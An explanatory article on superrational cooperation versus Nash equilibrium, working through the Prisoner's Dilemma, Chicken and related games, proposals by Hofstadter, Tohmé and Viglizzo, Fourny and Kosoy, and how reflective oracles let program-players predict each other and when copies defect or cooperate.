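# Can reflective oracles take players beyond Nash equilibrium to superrational cooperation?

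## How does superrational reasoning differ from Nash equilibrium?

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In some games, the only equilibrium leaves every player worse off than another outcome would. Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) that sufficiently rational players would avoid that result. He reasoned that in a symmetric game, where every player faces the same options and payoffs, equally rational players will choose alike, so each should make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. He called this superrationality.

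The dispute becomes more precise when the players are computer programs that can predict one another. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A proof from 2015 shows that players who use the oracle to maximise their own expected payoff play a Nash equilibrium. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, and others then asked whether players written differently could use it to reach Hofstadter's superrational cooperation instead. Judging their proposals requires knowing exactly where the two kinds of reasoning differ, which a game with two players and two moves is enough to show.

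### A game with one bad equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each action. They evaluate such a strategy by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In this table, a player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 1 − p + 2q. Cooperating rather than defecting therefore lowers the player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by two.

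Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same payoffs and lists three arguments for defecting. The one he finds most powerful is that defecting dominates cooperating, paying exactly one point more whatever the opponent does. Another is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. By the formula, a player gains by lowering p whenever it is above zero, and the opponent gains by lowering q in the same way, so the only equilibrium is p = q = 0. The third is that only defecting with certainty achieves the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. A defector gets at least 1, while a player who cooperates with probability p is guaranteed only 1 − p, so the security level is 1.

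All three arguments lead to a payoff of 1 each, when both players could have had 2. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available alternative makes some player better off and none worse off. Mutual defection is the only cell that is not Pareto optimal. The cells with one defector are, because any change would hurt the defector, who gets 3. With mixed strategies, the outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when at least one player cooperates for certain. If neither does, both can raise their probability of cooperating by the same small amount, and each player's expected payoff rises by that amount.

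### The argument for cooperating

The argument that rational players should cooperate here even in a single round predates Hofstadter. Howard traces it to Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* of 1966. In this argument, two players who are completely rational and know everything about the situation are very alike and face the same problem, so they will reach the same answer, as two good students do when given the same sum. Rapoport did not press the point and later preferred a different solution, the metagames of Nigel Howard (no connection with the 1988 paper), in which players choose policies for responding to each other's moves.

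Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 and mutual defection paid both $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

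Hofstadter starts from the premise that all the players are bright, face the same payoff table, and rely only on reasoning, including reasoning about how the others reason. If reasoning can determine the choice, it must lead every player to the same one, just as a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. Such players therefore either all cooperate or all defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each cooperates, knowing that the others have followed the same steps. Being rational is not enough for this. Each player must also rely on the others being rational, and on their relying on everyone else, and so on without end. This is why Hofstadter defines superrational thinkers recursively, as people who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

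Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The cooperators' reasons also disappointed Hofstadter. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. None of this refutes the argument, which is about people who all accept it. But it shows that a superrational player can earn less than the defectors when others don't reason the same way, since anyone who had cooperated for Hofstadter's reasons would also have received $15.

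### One choice varies, or all of them do

The difference between the two ways of reasoning fits in two lines. Write u(x, y) for the payoff to a player who uses probability x against an opponent who uses probability y. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium both players use a probability s* for which

u(s*, s*) ≥ u(x, s*) for every x.

The superrational rule calls for an s* for which

u(s*, s*) ≥ u(s, s) for every s.

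Nash equilibrium reasoning varies one player's probability while holding the opponent's at s*. Superrational reasoning varies every player's probability together, however many players there are, so it compares only cases in which they all use the same s. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) defines the rule this way and proves that every symmetric game with finitely many actions has a superrational solution, because a continuous payoff function on a closed and bounded set of probabilities has a maximum.

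In the running game, u(s, s) = 1 − s + 2s = 1 + s. This is largest at s = 1, so superrational players cooperate with certainty and get 2 each. A player who raises only their own probability of cooperating loses one point per unit. If both players' probabilities rise together, each player still loses that point but gains two from the opponent's change, for a net gain of one. Hofstadter did the same calculation with his dollar payoffs, got 1 + 3p − p², and also concluded that certain cooperation is best.

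Chicken shows that superrationality is more than being nice, despite the impression the Prisoner's Dilemma gives. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Swerving always yields 2, while going straight yields 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if not. The game has two equilibria without randomising, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also has a mixed equilibrium. A driver is indifferent between the two actions when 2 = 3q, where q is the opponent's probability of swerving, so both swerve with probability 2/3 and expect 2 each. This is no better than their security level, since either could guarantee 2 by swerving.

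If both drivers swerve with probability s, each expects

u(s, s) = 2s + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s².

Each driver's expected payoff is highest at s = 5/6, where it is 25/12, or about 2.08. So superrational drivers swerve more often than drivers in the mixed equilibrium, but not always. The chance of going straight while the other driver swerves is worth the risk of a crash, as long as both drivers take that risk equally. Neither driver is playing a best response, because going straight against an opponent who swerves five times in six yields an expected 2.5, and an ordinary payoff maximiser would do so every time.

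Whether superrational players should randomise depends on the payoffs. Tohmé and Viglizzo work through a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. These cancel out on average, so randomising only adds the risk of a crash, and the superrational choice is to swerve for certain. Randomising is essential in other games, such as Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, where one of twenty people can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. Nobody wins if everyone sends one or if nobody does, so the superrational choice is to send with probability 1/20, which gives each person a chance of winning a little below 2%.

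The superrational outcome is also not always the best one available, because it requires identical behaviour even when players would do better by acting differently. In Chicken, using a shared coin to decide which driver swerves and which goes straight would give each an average of 2.5, more than the superrational 25/12, but players who randomise separately cannot reproduce this. The gap is wider in a small game that Tohmé and Viglizzo describe, where both players get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Under the superrational rule, each player tosses a coin, for an expected payoff of 1/2. In the two equilibria where the players act differently, both get 1.

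### Does a similar mind give a reason to cooperate?

One of Hofstadter's friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the letter and then defected. He said his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' moves as fixed, and defecting pays more against fixed moves. He was raising the main objection to superrationality, which is that one player's decision does not cause another's, however alike the players are.

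Hofstadter agrees that there is no causal link between the players' choices, but says his argument doesn't need one. He imagines a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone who has written 49 rechecks the division and corrects it to 39. The correction doesn't change what is in the envelopes, but that person now has good reason to expect 39 in them. In the same way, someone who reaches a decision by reasoning learns something about what similar reasoners have decided. On this view, a player's own choice is evidence of the other player's choice, even if the other player has already moved.

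The payoffs in the running game determine how strong the evidence has to be. If the opponent matches the player's choice with probability m, whichever choice it is, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2m, and defecting has an expected payoff of m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m. Cooperating is better when m exceeds 3/4, so the players need not be perfect copies, but a vague resemblance is not enough.

A defender of equilibrium can accept all of this arithmetic and still defect. The dispute is about whether players should choose according to the payoff they can expect on learning that they have made a choice, or the payoff that the choice causes. By the causal standard m is irrelevant, because a player's choice doesn't affect the opponent's move, and defecting adds a point whatever that move is. Hofstadter's premise that rational players think alike doesn't settle the dispute, because it also holds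 in the standard treatment, where both players defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the usual assumptions, rationality and common knowledge, under which both players follow the dominance argument to that result. To reach cooperation, Hofstadter also has to treat a player's own answer as still open and let everyone else's answer change with it, a step his critics reject.

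Ghislain Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, thinks that both sides have misdescribed the matter. He distinguishes causation from dependence. "If this player had chosen otherwise, the other would have too" can be true, he argues, even if neither player influences the other, and the choice is then more than evidence of what the other player does. This gives superrational players a better claim to be choosing between real alternatives. But someone who thinks the opponent's move would have stayed the same has no reason to accept the conditional, so the disagreement continues, now over whether the conditional is true.

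Howard avoids the philosophy by replacing the people with programs that receive each other's code. He shows that a program can recognise an exact copy of itself, cooperate with it and defect against every other program. Whether two players are alike then depends only on whether their code is identical. Howard notes that even a few extra spaces in one line would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other.

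### Games that look different from each side

Hofstadter's argument requires two kinds of symmetry. The players must face the same problem, or there is no reason to expect them to reach the same answer, and their actions must correspond, or "the same choice" has no meaning. Neither condition holds in general. Two firms with different costs, or a buyer and a seller, have different payoffs and may also have different actions to choose from.

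The standard illustration is the Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, at a boxing match or at the ballet. The first gets 2 from boxing together and 1 from ballet together, the second gets the reverse, and if they go to different places both get 0. Tohmé and Viglizzo ask what happens if both choose boxing with the same probability p. The first player expects 1 − 2p + 3p² and the second 2 − 4p + 3p². The two players disagree about the best p, so the rule has no solution. (The paper puts the two optima at 1/3 and 2/3. Those are actually the low points of the curves. The first player does best at p = 1 and the second at p = 0, which makes the disagreement total and leaves the conclusion standing.)

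Whether a game has a superrational answer can depend on which actions count as the same, and Hofstadter's argument does not settle that. The Battle of the Sexes, for example, becomes symmetric if its actions are renamed "my favourite" and "your favourite". If both players insist on their own favourite with probability s, each has an expected payoff of 3s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each insists with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3. Relabelling cannot make a game symmetric if its payoffs really do differ between the players. Even when both players agree on the best shared action, it may be a poor one. Tohmé and Viglizzo give an asymmetric game in which the best shared action gives each player 1, while a pair of different actions would have given each 2.

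### Three attempts at a more general theory

Tohmé and Viglizzo's own contribution concerns what players would have to believe. In game theory, a player's type is a full description of their beliefs about the others' actions and types. A player of a superrational type is certain that all the others are of the same type and that they will all play the same action, one that is best if everyone plays it. These beliefs alone do not produce cooperation, because a player who is certain that the opponent will cooperate in the running game can defect and collect 3. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore also require that a player of this type plays the action they expect from the others. When every player meets both conditions and only one action qualifies, the superrational outcome follows.

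Stated this way, the result comes close to assuming what it was meant to explain. *Superrational types* acknowledges this fairly openly, since its players limit their options by identifying with one another. Tohmé and Viglizzo respond that the known conditions for reaching a Nash equilibrium are also demanding, because they too require players to know one another's actions. The theory does not settle every symmetric game. If two actions are equally good when everyone takes the same one, superrational players may choose different ones and get neither good outcome. A later part of the paper lets the players draw their types from different sets, but the theory still applies only to symmetric games.

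Fourny gets past symmetry by requiring perfect prediction instead of identical choices. He assumes that the players are rational and correctly foresee the outcome, and that this would still have been true if any of them had acted differently. From this he derives a procedure that eliminates outcomes in rounds. In each round, every player works out the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves. The procedure then simultaneously removes every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee, because that player would have foreseen it and acted differently. Each later round recalculates the guarantees using only the outcomes that remain.

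In the running game, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where a lone cooperator gets 0. In the outcomes that remain, cooperating guarantees 2 and defecting only 1, so mutual defection is removed too, leaving mutual cooperation. These steps don't require the players to have the same payoffs, as another of Fourny's examples shows (the action names are new here).

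| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is the row player's best action against every column. The column player's best reply to it is Right, so the Nash equilibrium gives the row player 5 and the column player 6, although Top and Left would give them 6 and 8. Fourny's procedure reaches the better outcome in two rounds. At the start the row player can guarantee 5 and the column player 3, and only three cells give both of them at least that much: Top–Left, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Right. Among those cells, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, and only Top–Left gives both players at least these new amounts. Fourny argues that the row player could not get 7 by switching to Bottom, because the column player would have foreseen the switch and would not have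 chosen Left for a payoff of 0.

When an outcome survives the procedure, it is unique and Pareto optimal, and in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's. But some games have no surviving outcome. Of about 12 million three-by-three games that Fourny reports on, about 9 million had a solution. Chicken has none. In his version, a driver who swerves gets 2 if the other swerves too and 1 otherwise. The first round eliminates the crash. Going straight then guarantees each driver 3, but no outcome pays 3 to both, so the second round eliminates everything left. The method also covers only games without randomising and without ties, which excludes the version of Chicken discussed earlier, where swerving pays 2 in either case. Breaking the tie in either direction does not help, because the second round again eliminates everything. The method therefore extends to asymmetric games but gives no answer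 in some symmetric ones, including one that the superrational rule solves easily.

Vanessa Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, instead proposes a solution that exists for every game. At the first level of her construction, each player picks a rule that takes the other's action and returns an action, possibly at random. Every rule must have at least one action that it might return whatever the other player does. If two such rules keep responding to each other, play settles into a single long-run pattern, which determines the payoffs. At the second level, players pick rules for responding to first-level rules, and higher levels continue in the same way. The construction resembles Nigel Howard's metagames, but Kosoy adds a stability test. She assumes that players choose better rules more often but still make mistakes, with mistakes that lose more payoff being rarer, and then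 takes the limit as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. The test is meant to remove equilibria such as the one in which both players' rules always defect, because some other rules do just as well against an unconditional defector and better against everyone else.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kosoy expects the first level to have one stable result, in which both players answer cooperation with cooperation and answer defection with cooperation only very rarely. Two players following these rules may not both cooperate at first, but eventually one of the rare acts of forgiveness leads them to mutual cooperation, and they keep cooperating from then on. Kosoy writes that "we believe" this, but gives no proof. Armstrong asked in the comments whether the result depends only on how the players rank the four outcomes. Kosoy replied that it does not, because the rules stop being an equilibrium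 if mutual cooperation pays less than the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. In the running game, mutual cooperation pays 2 and that average is 1.5, so this problem does not arise.

Solutions therefore exist for both symmetric and asymmetric games, but much less is known about their properties. Kosoy leaves open whether they stabilize at higher levels and whether they are always Pareto optimal, the property that made superrationality attractive. Unlike the other two proposals, hers treats the rules as programs, and she suggests that these programs could use reflective oracles to predict one another.

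## What is a reflective oracle, and why can there be more than one?

Howard's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, just has to compare its opponent's code with its own. A program that responds to any opponent has to predict the opponent's move, and the obvious way is to run the opponent's code. This fails when the opponent does the same, because the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever chooses a move.

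Even with unlimited computing power, two players can't always predict each other and act on their predictions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), the paper that introduced these devices, shows why with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, which use no randomness, and each has the other's code. If the first is going to play heads and the second predicts this, the second plays tails. But then the first, predicting that, would have played tails too. Every pair of choices has a loser who would have chosen differently after a correct prediction, so at least one program must fail to predict the other or fail to act on its prediction. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who made a similar point in 1987 when he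 wrote that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing against them.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a given program will ever finish, which no program can do in general. A player with one could check that a simulation will end before starting it. But a halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, and a player that consults one is no longer an ordinary program. The device can't be extended to cover such players while keeping its answers fixed, because a program could query it about what the program is about to output and then output the opposite.

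### What the oracle has to get right

A reflective oracle avoids this trap by answering some questions at random. It deals with programs that can flip biased coins and can also call the oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program of this kind and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. M must finish with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, when M itself runs with the same oracle. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

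- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 (yes) with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0 (no) with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. In the running game, output 1 can stand for cooperating and output 0 for defecting, so a player can ask the oracle whether its opponent cooperates with probability greater than p.

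Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query. An oracle can therefore be fully described by an infinite table that lists, for each query, the probability that the answer is 1. Independence also means that players can't use the oracle as a shared coin. If two drivers in Chicken make the same query, each gets a separate random answer, so they can't use it to agree on who swerves.

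The definition is a test that a table of answers either passes or fails, and it doesn't provide a way to produce the answers. A table passes if it correctly describes what every program would do when using that table. Changing an entry can change what the programs do, which may make other entries wrong. So it isn't obvious that any table passes, or that only one does.

Later versions of the definition also cover programs that may run forever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a version in which the oracle treats each program as having a single probability q of outputting 1. The value of q must be at least the program's true probability of outputting 1, and at most 1 minus its probability of outputting 0. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. For a program that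 always finishes, the two limits are equal, so the simpler definition is enough.

### Programs that ask about themselves

Suppose a program M makes the query (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should have answered 1 with certainty. If x is above 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should have answered 0 with certainty. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle must answer this query by tossing a fair coin, and M outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

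A reflective oracle's answers about M are random only when the threshold in the query is exactly one half. Every reflective oracle always answers yes when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and no when the threshold is 0.51. The same argument works for other thresholds, so if M instead queries (M, 1/3) and does the opposite of the answer, it must output 1 exactly a third of the time.

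This also works for Matching Pennies. Suppose the first player chooses heads if the oracle answers that the second is more likely than not to choose heads, and the second chooses tails if the oracle answers the same about the first. If either player favoured one side, the other's response would make that choice wrong. The only consistent result is that both choose heads half the time, which is also the game's Nash equilibrium.

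If the first program instead makes the query (M, 1/2) and outputs the answer, M outputs 1 with probability x. The table shows what the two conditions require of the oracle in each case.

| Probability x that the oracle answers 1 | Required x if M outputs the opposite | Required x if M repeats the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything | Anything |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

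For the self-opposing program, only x = 1/2 meets the requirement in its row. For the self-repeating program, 0, 1/2 and 1 all do. If the oracle always answers 0, M always outputs 0, and if it always answers 1, M always outputs 1, so the oracle is right in both cases. If it answers at random with x = 1/2, M outputs 1 half the time, which is the case where the oracle may randomise.

So there is more than one reflective oracle, and the same program can behave differently with different ones. Whether M outputs 0 or 1 depends on which oracle it runs with. The same thing happens between players. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if the oracle predicts that the other is more likely than not to cooperate. Then, depending on the oracle, both may cooperate, both may defect, or each may cooperate half the time, and the oracle's predictions are correct in all three cases.

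Some programs leave the oracle even more freedom. Let C be a program that tosses a fair coin and outputs the result, and let another program make the query (C, 1/2) and repeat the answer. Since C outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, and the second program then outputs 1 with that same probability. But the average of two reflective oracles need not be a reflective oracle. For the self-repeating program, x = 0 and x = 1/2 are both consistent, but their average, x = 1/4, is not.

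### Why at least one oracle exists

These examples involve one or two queries at a time. A reflective oracle has to be right about every program at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Kakutani's theorem is about a rule f that assigns to each point x of a set S not a single point but a whole set f(x) of points in S. The theorem guarantees a fixed point, meaning some x that belongs to its own f(x), under the following conditions:

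- S is nonempty, convex and compact. Convex means that S contains every point on the line between any two of its points. In finitely many dimensions, compact means closed and bounded.
- For every x in S, the set f(x) is also nonempty, convex and compact.
- The graph of f is closed. If a sequence of points x₁, x₂, … approaches x, and points y₁, y₂, … taken from f(x₁), f(x₂), … approach y, then y belongs to f(x).

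An oracle has infinitely many entries, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. Benja Fallenstein states one in *Multibit reflective oracles*, a forum post that proves existence for a more general kind of oracle. This version also requires S to lie in a locally convex topological vector space, and the space of lists with one number per query is one.

In the 2015 paper, a point of S is a pair of tables, one listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the other listing the probability that each program outputs 1. All the entries lie between 0 and 1, which makes S convex and compact. The rule f takes such a pair and returns every pair that is an acceptable correction of it. In the corrected table of oracle answers, the entry for (M, p) is 1 if M's probability of outputting 1 in the old pair is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from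 0 to 1 if it is exactly p.

To correct the table of outputs, we follow each program through one step. If the program halts, its corrected entry is its output. If it flips a coin, the entry is the weighted average of the entries for the two programs it could continue as. If it calls the oracle, the weights in the average come from the table of answers. At a fixed point, the pair of tables is an acceptable correction of itself. Following the programs step by step then shows that the table of outputs matches what the programs do with that oracle, and that the oracle's answers about them are correct.

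The theorem applies because the oracle can randomise. For the self-opposing program, the required answer jumps from 1 to 0 as x passes 1/2. If the oracle had to answer a definite 0 or 1, the graph of the required value against x would have a gap at the jump, and no x would equal its required value. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 at that point fills the gap with a vertical line. The graph must then cross the diagonal, where x equals its required value, and it does so once, at 1/2. For the self-repeating program, the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 instead, and the graph meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1.

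Fallenstein and colleagues prove a stronger result. If we fix the answers to any chosen queries in advance, some oracle gives those answers and is right about all other queries. Each of the self-repeating program's three outcomes therefore belongs to a complete reflective oracle. For example, if we fix the answer to (M, 1/2) as 1, some oracle with that answer is right about everything else. M repeats the answer, so it outputs 1 with certainty, and the fixed answer is also right. The same argument works for 0 and for a fair coin toss.

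### How to measure and copy a probability

The oracle answers only yes or no, but a program can ask it several questions to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. The program asks whether it exceeds 1/2 and gets a yes, then asks about 3/4 and gets a no. The answers for 5/8 and 11/16 are both yes, which places the probability between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each question halves the range, so ten questions leave a range of less than 0.001. Stuart Armstrong's *Reflective oracles and superationality* (2015) gives the general result that estimating a probability to within δ takes a number of questions proportional to log(1/δ).

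If the program asks about exactly the right number, the oracle may answer randomly, but either answer leaves that number at one end of the remaining range, so the search still closes in on it. The program can't, in general, establish the exact value in a finite number of questions.

A program can match its opponent's probability of cooperating without first measuring it. It can draw a threshold r at random between 0 and 1, ask whether the opponent's probability of cooperating exceeds r, and cooperate if the answer is yes. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.7, r falls below 0.7 seven times in ten, so the program also cooperates with probability 0.7.

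The program can't put r itself in a query, because a query must contain a fraction and a number drawn from a continuous range has infinitely many digits. Picking r from a fine grid gives an approximate copy. For an exact copy, the program can draw the binary digits of r one at a time while it narrows down the opponent's probability, and stop once it is clear which is larger. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a general procedure of this kind to show that programs can act with any probability they can estimate in this way. Each new digit has an even chance of settling the comparison, so the program needs two queries on average. It might need any number of them, but it finishes with probability 1, which is all the definition requires.

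Many more oracles are possible when programs copy each other. If two programs each cooperate with whatever probability the other does, any shared probability is consistent, so there is an oracle for every probability from never cooperating to always cooperating.

### Which oracles can be computed?

The existence proof gives no method for finding an oracle, and no program can compute one completely. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired accuracy, the probability that a particular reflective oracle answers 1 to each query. Then we could write a program T that computes this probability for the query (T, 1/2) and outputs 0 if it is high and 1 if it is low. T uses no randomness, so its output is always the same, and the oracle must give that output as its answer with certainty. But T outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. Randomising the answer no longer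 avoids the contradiction, because T computes the answer's probability instead of querying the oracle.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. This means a program can produce a series of approximations to each entry that converges to the true value, although nobody can tell how close it is at any given time.

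Their program lists all possible queries and builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it looks for a table covering the first k queries, with entries in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It checks a candidate by running the relevant programs for k steps, cutting off any that take longer or make a query further down the list. If the outputs from these runs don't contradict the table, it moves on to stage k + 1 and refines the table. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back and tries another table. It can't run out of candidates altogether, because rounding the entries of a true reflective oracle always gives a table that passes. Since each stage has only finitely many possible tables, each part of the table eventually settles.

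Leike and colleagues show that, as a consequence, no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs halt. The oracles answer questions about what programs output, but their random answers remove enough information to prevent this. The proof by Leike and colleagues covers programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to any finite number, which is needed for players with more than two actions.

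The task is much easier for a fixed, finite set of queries. Suppose there are n queries, the programs in them make no queries outside the set, and none calls the oracle more than B times. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives correct answers for the whole set, so any method for finding equilibria will find such answers. For the self-repeating program, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. The second copies the first, so that the first can respond to its own probability as if it were another player's. The third plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, with payoffs that force the copy to be exact.

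Another approach is to require correct answers only about programs that finish quickly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, describes such oracles and says they are explicitly computable. The argument against computing a full oracle doesn't rule them out, because a program that computed the oracle's answer about itself could take longer than the time limit, and the oracle may then give any answer.

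Limiting each program's running time is not enough. A program could simulate another for a while and, if the simulation didn't finish, ask the oracle about a copy of itself with a much larger time allowance. That copy could do the same, and the chain of questions would eventually reveal the output of any program that halts, however long it takes. The post therefore uses the first program's allowance to limit the running time and query length of every program in the chain. This leaves finitely many queries to answer correctly.

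Even these oracles would be powerful, because a single query can establish whether any sequence of coin flips makes a program output 1. The query is whether the probability of that output exceeds some number smaller than the chance of any one sequence. A commenter on the post objected that its proof that these oracles exist isn't rigorous, but expected that it could be repaired.

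## Why do payoff maximisers with an oracle defect even against copies?

A reflective oracle lets a program predict its opponent, even when the opponent is a copy of itself. Whether the program cooperates depends on how it uses the prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, and they used the oracle to build a best-response agent. This program predicts the other players and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, treating their behaviour as fixed.

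### An agent that makes one query

The agent's world is a program W, which may toss coins and call the oracle. In a two-player game, W runs the agent, A, and the other player's program, then returns the outcome.

To compare its actions, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they cause. Let V(a) be the world program W with the agent's action replaced by a and everything else running as before. Inserting the action the agent really takes, A(), must give back the real world, so W() = V(A()). Whoever sets up the problem supplies V, rather than the agent working it out.

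The construction requires payoffs between 0 and 1, so we divide the running game's payoffs by 3. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each player 1/3, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Action 1 is cooperating and action 0 is defecting.

The agent can't estimate an action's average payoff by running V many times, because V runs the opponent, which may be doing the same thing. The solution is a small comparison program, E, which does the following:

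1. Run V(1) once and note the agent's payoff, u₁.
2. Run V(0) once and note the agent's payoff, u₀.
3. Output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

Over the coin tosses and oracle answers, E has a probability above 1/2 of outputting 1 exactly when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The agent therefore only has to make the query (E, 1/2) and output the answer. This can't cause an endless loop, because the opponent that E runs also makes one query and stops.

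### Why these agents play Nash equilibria

Suppose each of n players has a comparison program of this kind, E₁ to Eₙ, and player i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) as a reflective oracle must.

If action 1 has the higher expected payoff for player i, then Eᵢ outputs 1 more than half the time, so a reflective oracle answers 1 with certainty and the player takes the better action. If action 0 is better, the oracle answers 0 with certainty. If the two are equally good, Eᵢ outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, and any mix of the two actions is a best response. The oracle is therefore right about all n queries exactly when every player plays a best response, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. Players with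 more actions can compare the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

Every equilibrium of the game also arises from some oracle. Given any equilibrium, we can fix its probabilities as the oracle's answers to the n queries. As the previous section explained, some oracle gives those answers and answers all other queries correctly. Its answers to the n queries are also correct, because the probabilities form an equilibrium. In Chicken, each of the three equilibria therefore arises from some oracle. But if both drivers run the same code and make the same query, the oracle must give both the same probability, which leaves only the equilibrium where each swerves with probability 2/3.

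jessicata (2015), in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, announced a draft of this result and credited a comment by Christiano with suggesting this kind of oracle. The 2025 version of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, the paper by Wyeth and colleagues, finds a similar link in known repeated games, where players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule converge to approximate Nash equilibria.

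### Defecting against identical code

In the running game, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The expected payoff is 2q/3 for cooperating and (1 + 2q)/3 for defecting. The difference is −1/3 for every q, so E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. Because this is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent defects.

E runs the opponent afresh each time, so a single comparison can be misleading. Cooperating looks better by 1/3 if the opponent cooperates in the first run and defects in the second, and worse by 1 if the opponent defects in the first and cooperates in the second. These two cases are equally likely, so they also average −1/3.

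The same is true if the opponent is an exact copy. W then runs A twice, and V replaces only one of the results. The agent may be able to predict that its copy will do exactly what it does, but the comparison doesn't use that fact. Choosing a different oracle doesn't help either, because mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, so every reflective oracle leads to it.

A causal reasoner can defect even if it treats its own action as evidence about what its copy will do. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their oracle's conditions to an idea from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, that an action ratifies itself if it is still causally best after the agent learns that it will take it. Suppose an agent learns that it will cooperate and concludes that its copy will too. Defecting would then raise its payoff in the original game from 2 to 3, so cooperating doesn't ratify itself.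 If the agent instead learns that it will defect, it expects its copy to defect too. Switching to cooperation would then lower its payoff from 1 to 0, so defecting ratifies itself.

### Changing every copy's action at once

We now replace V(a) with C(a), the world program in which every copy of the agent takes action a. The agent's payoff is 2/3 under C(1) and 1/3 under C(0), so the difference is +1/3. The new comparison program outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, so the oracle must answer 1 and both copies cooperate.

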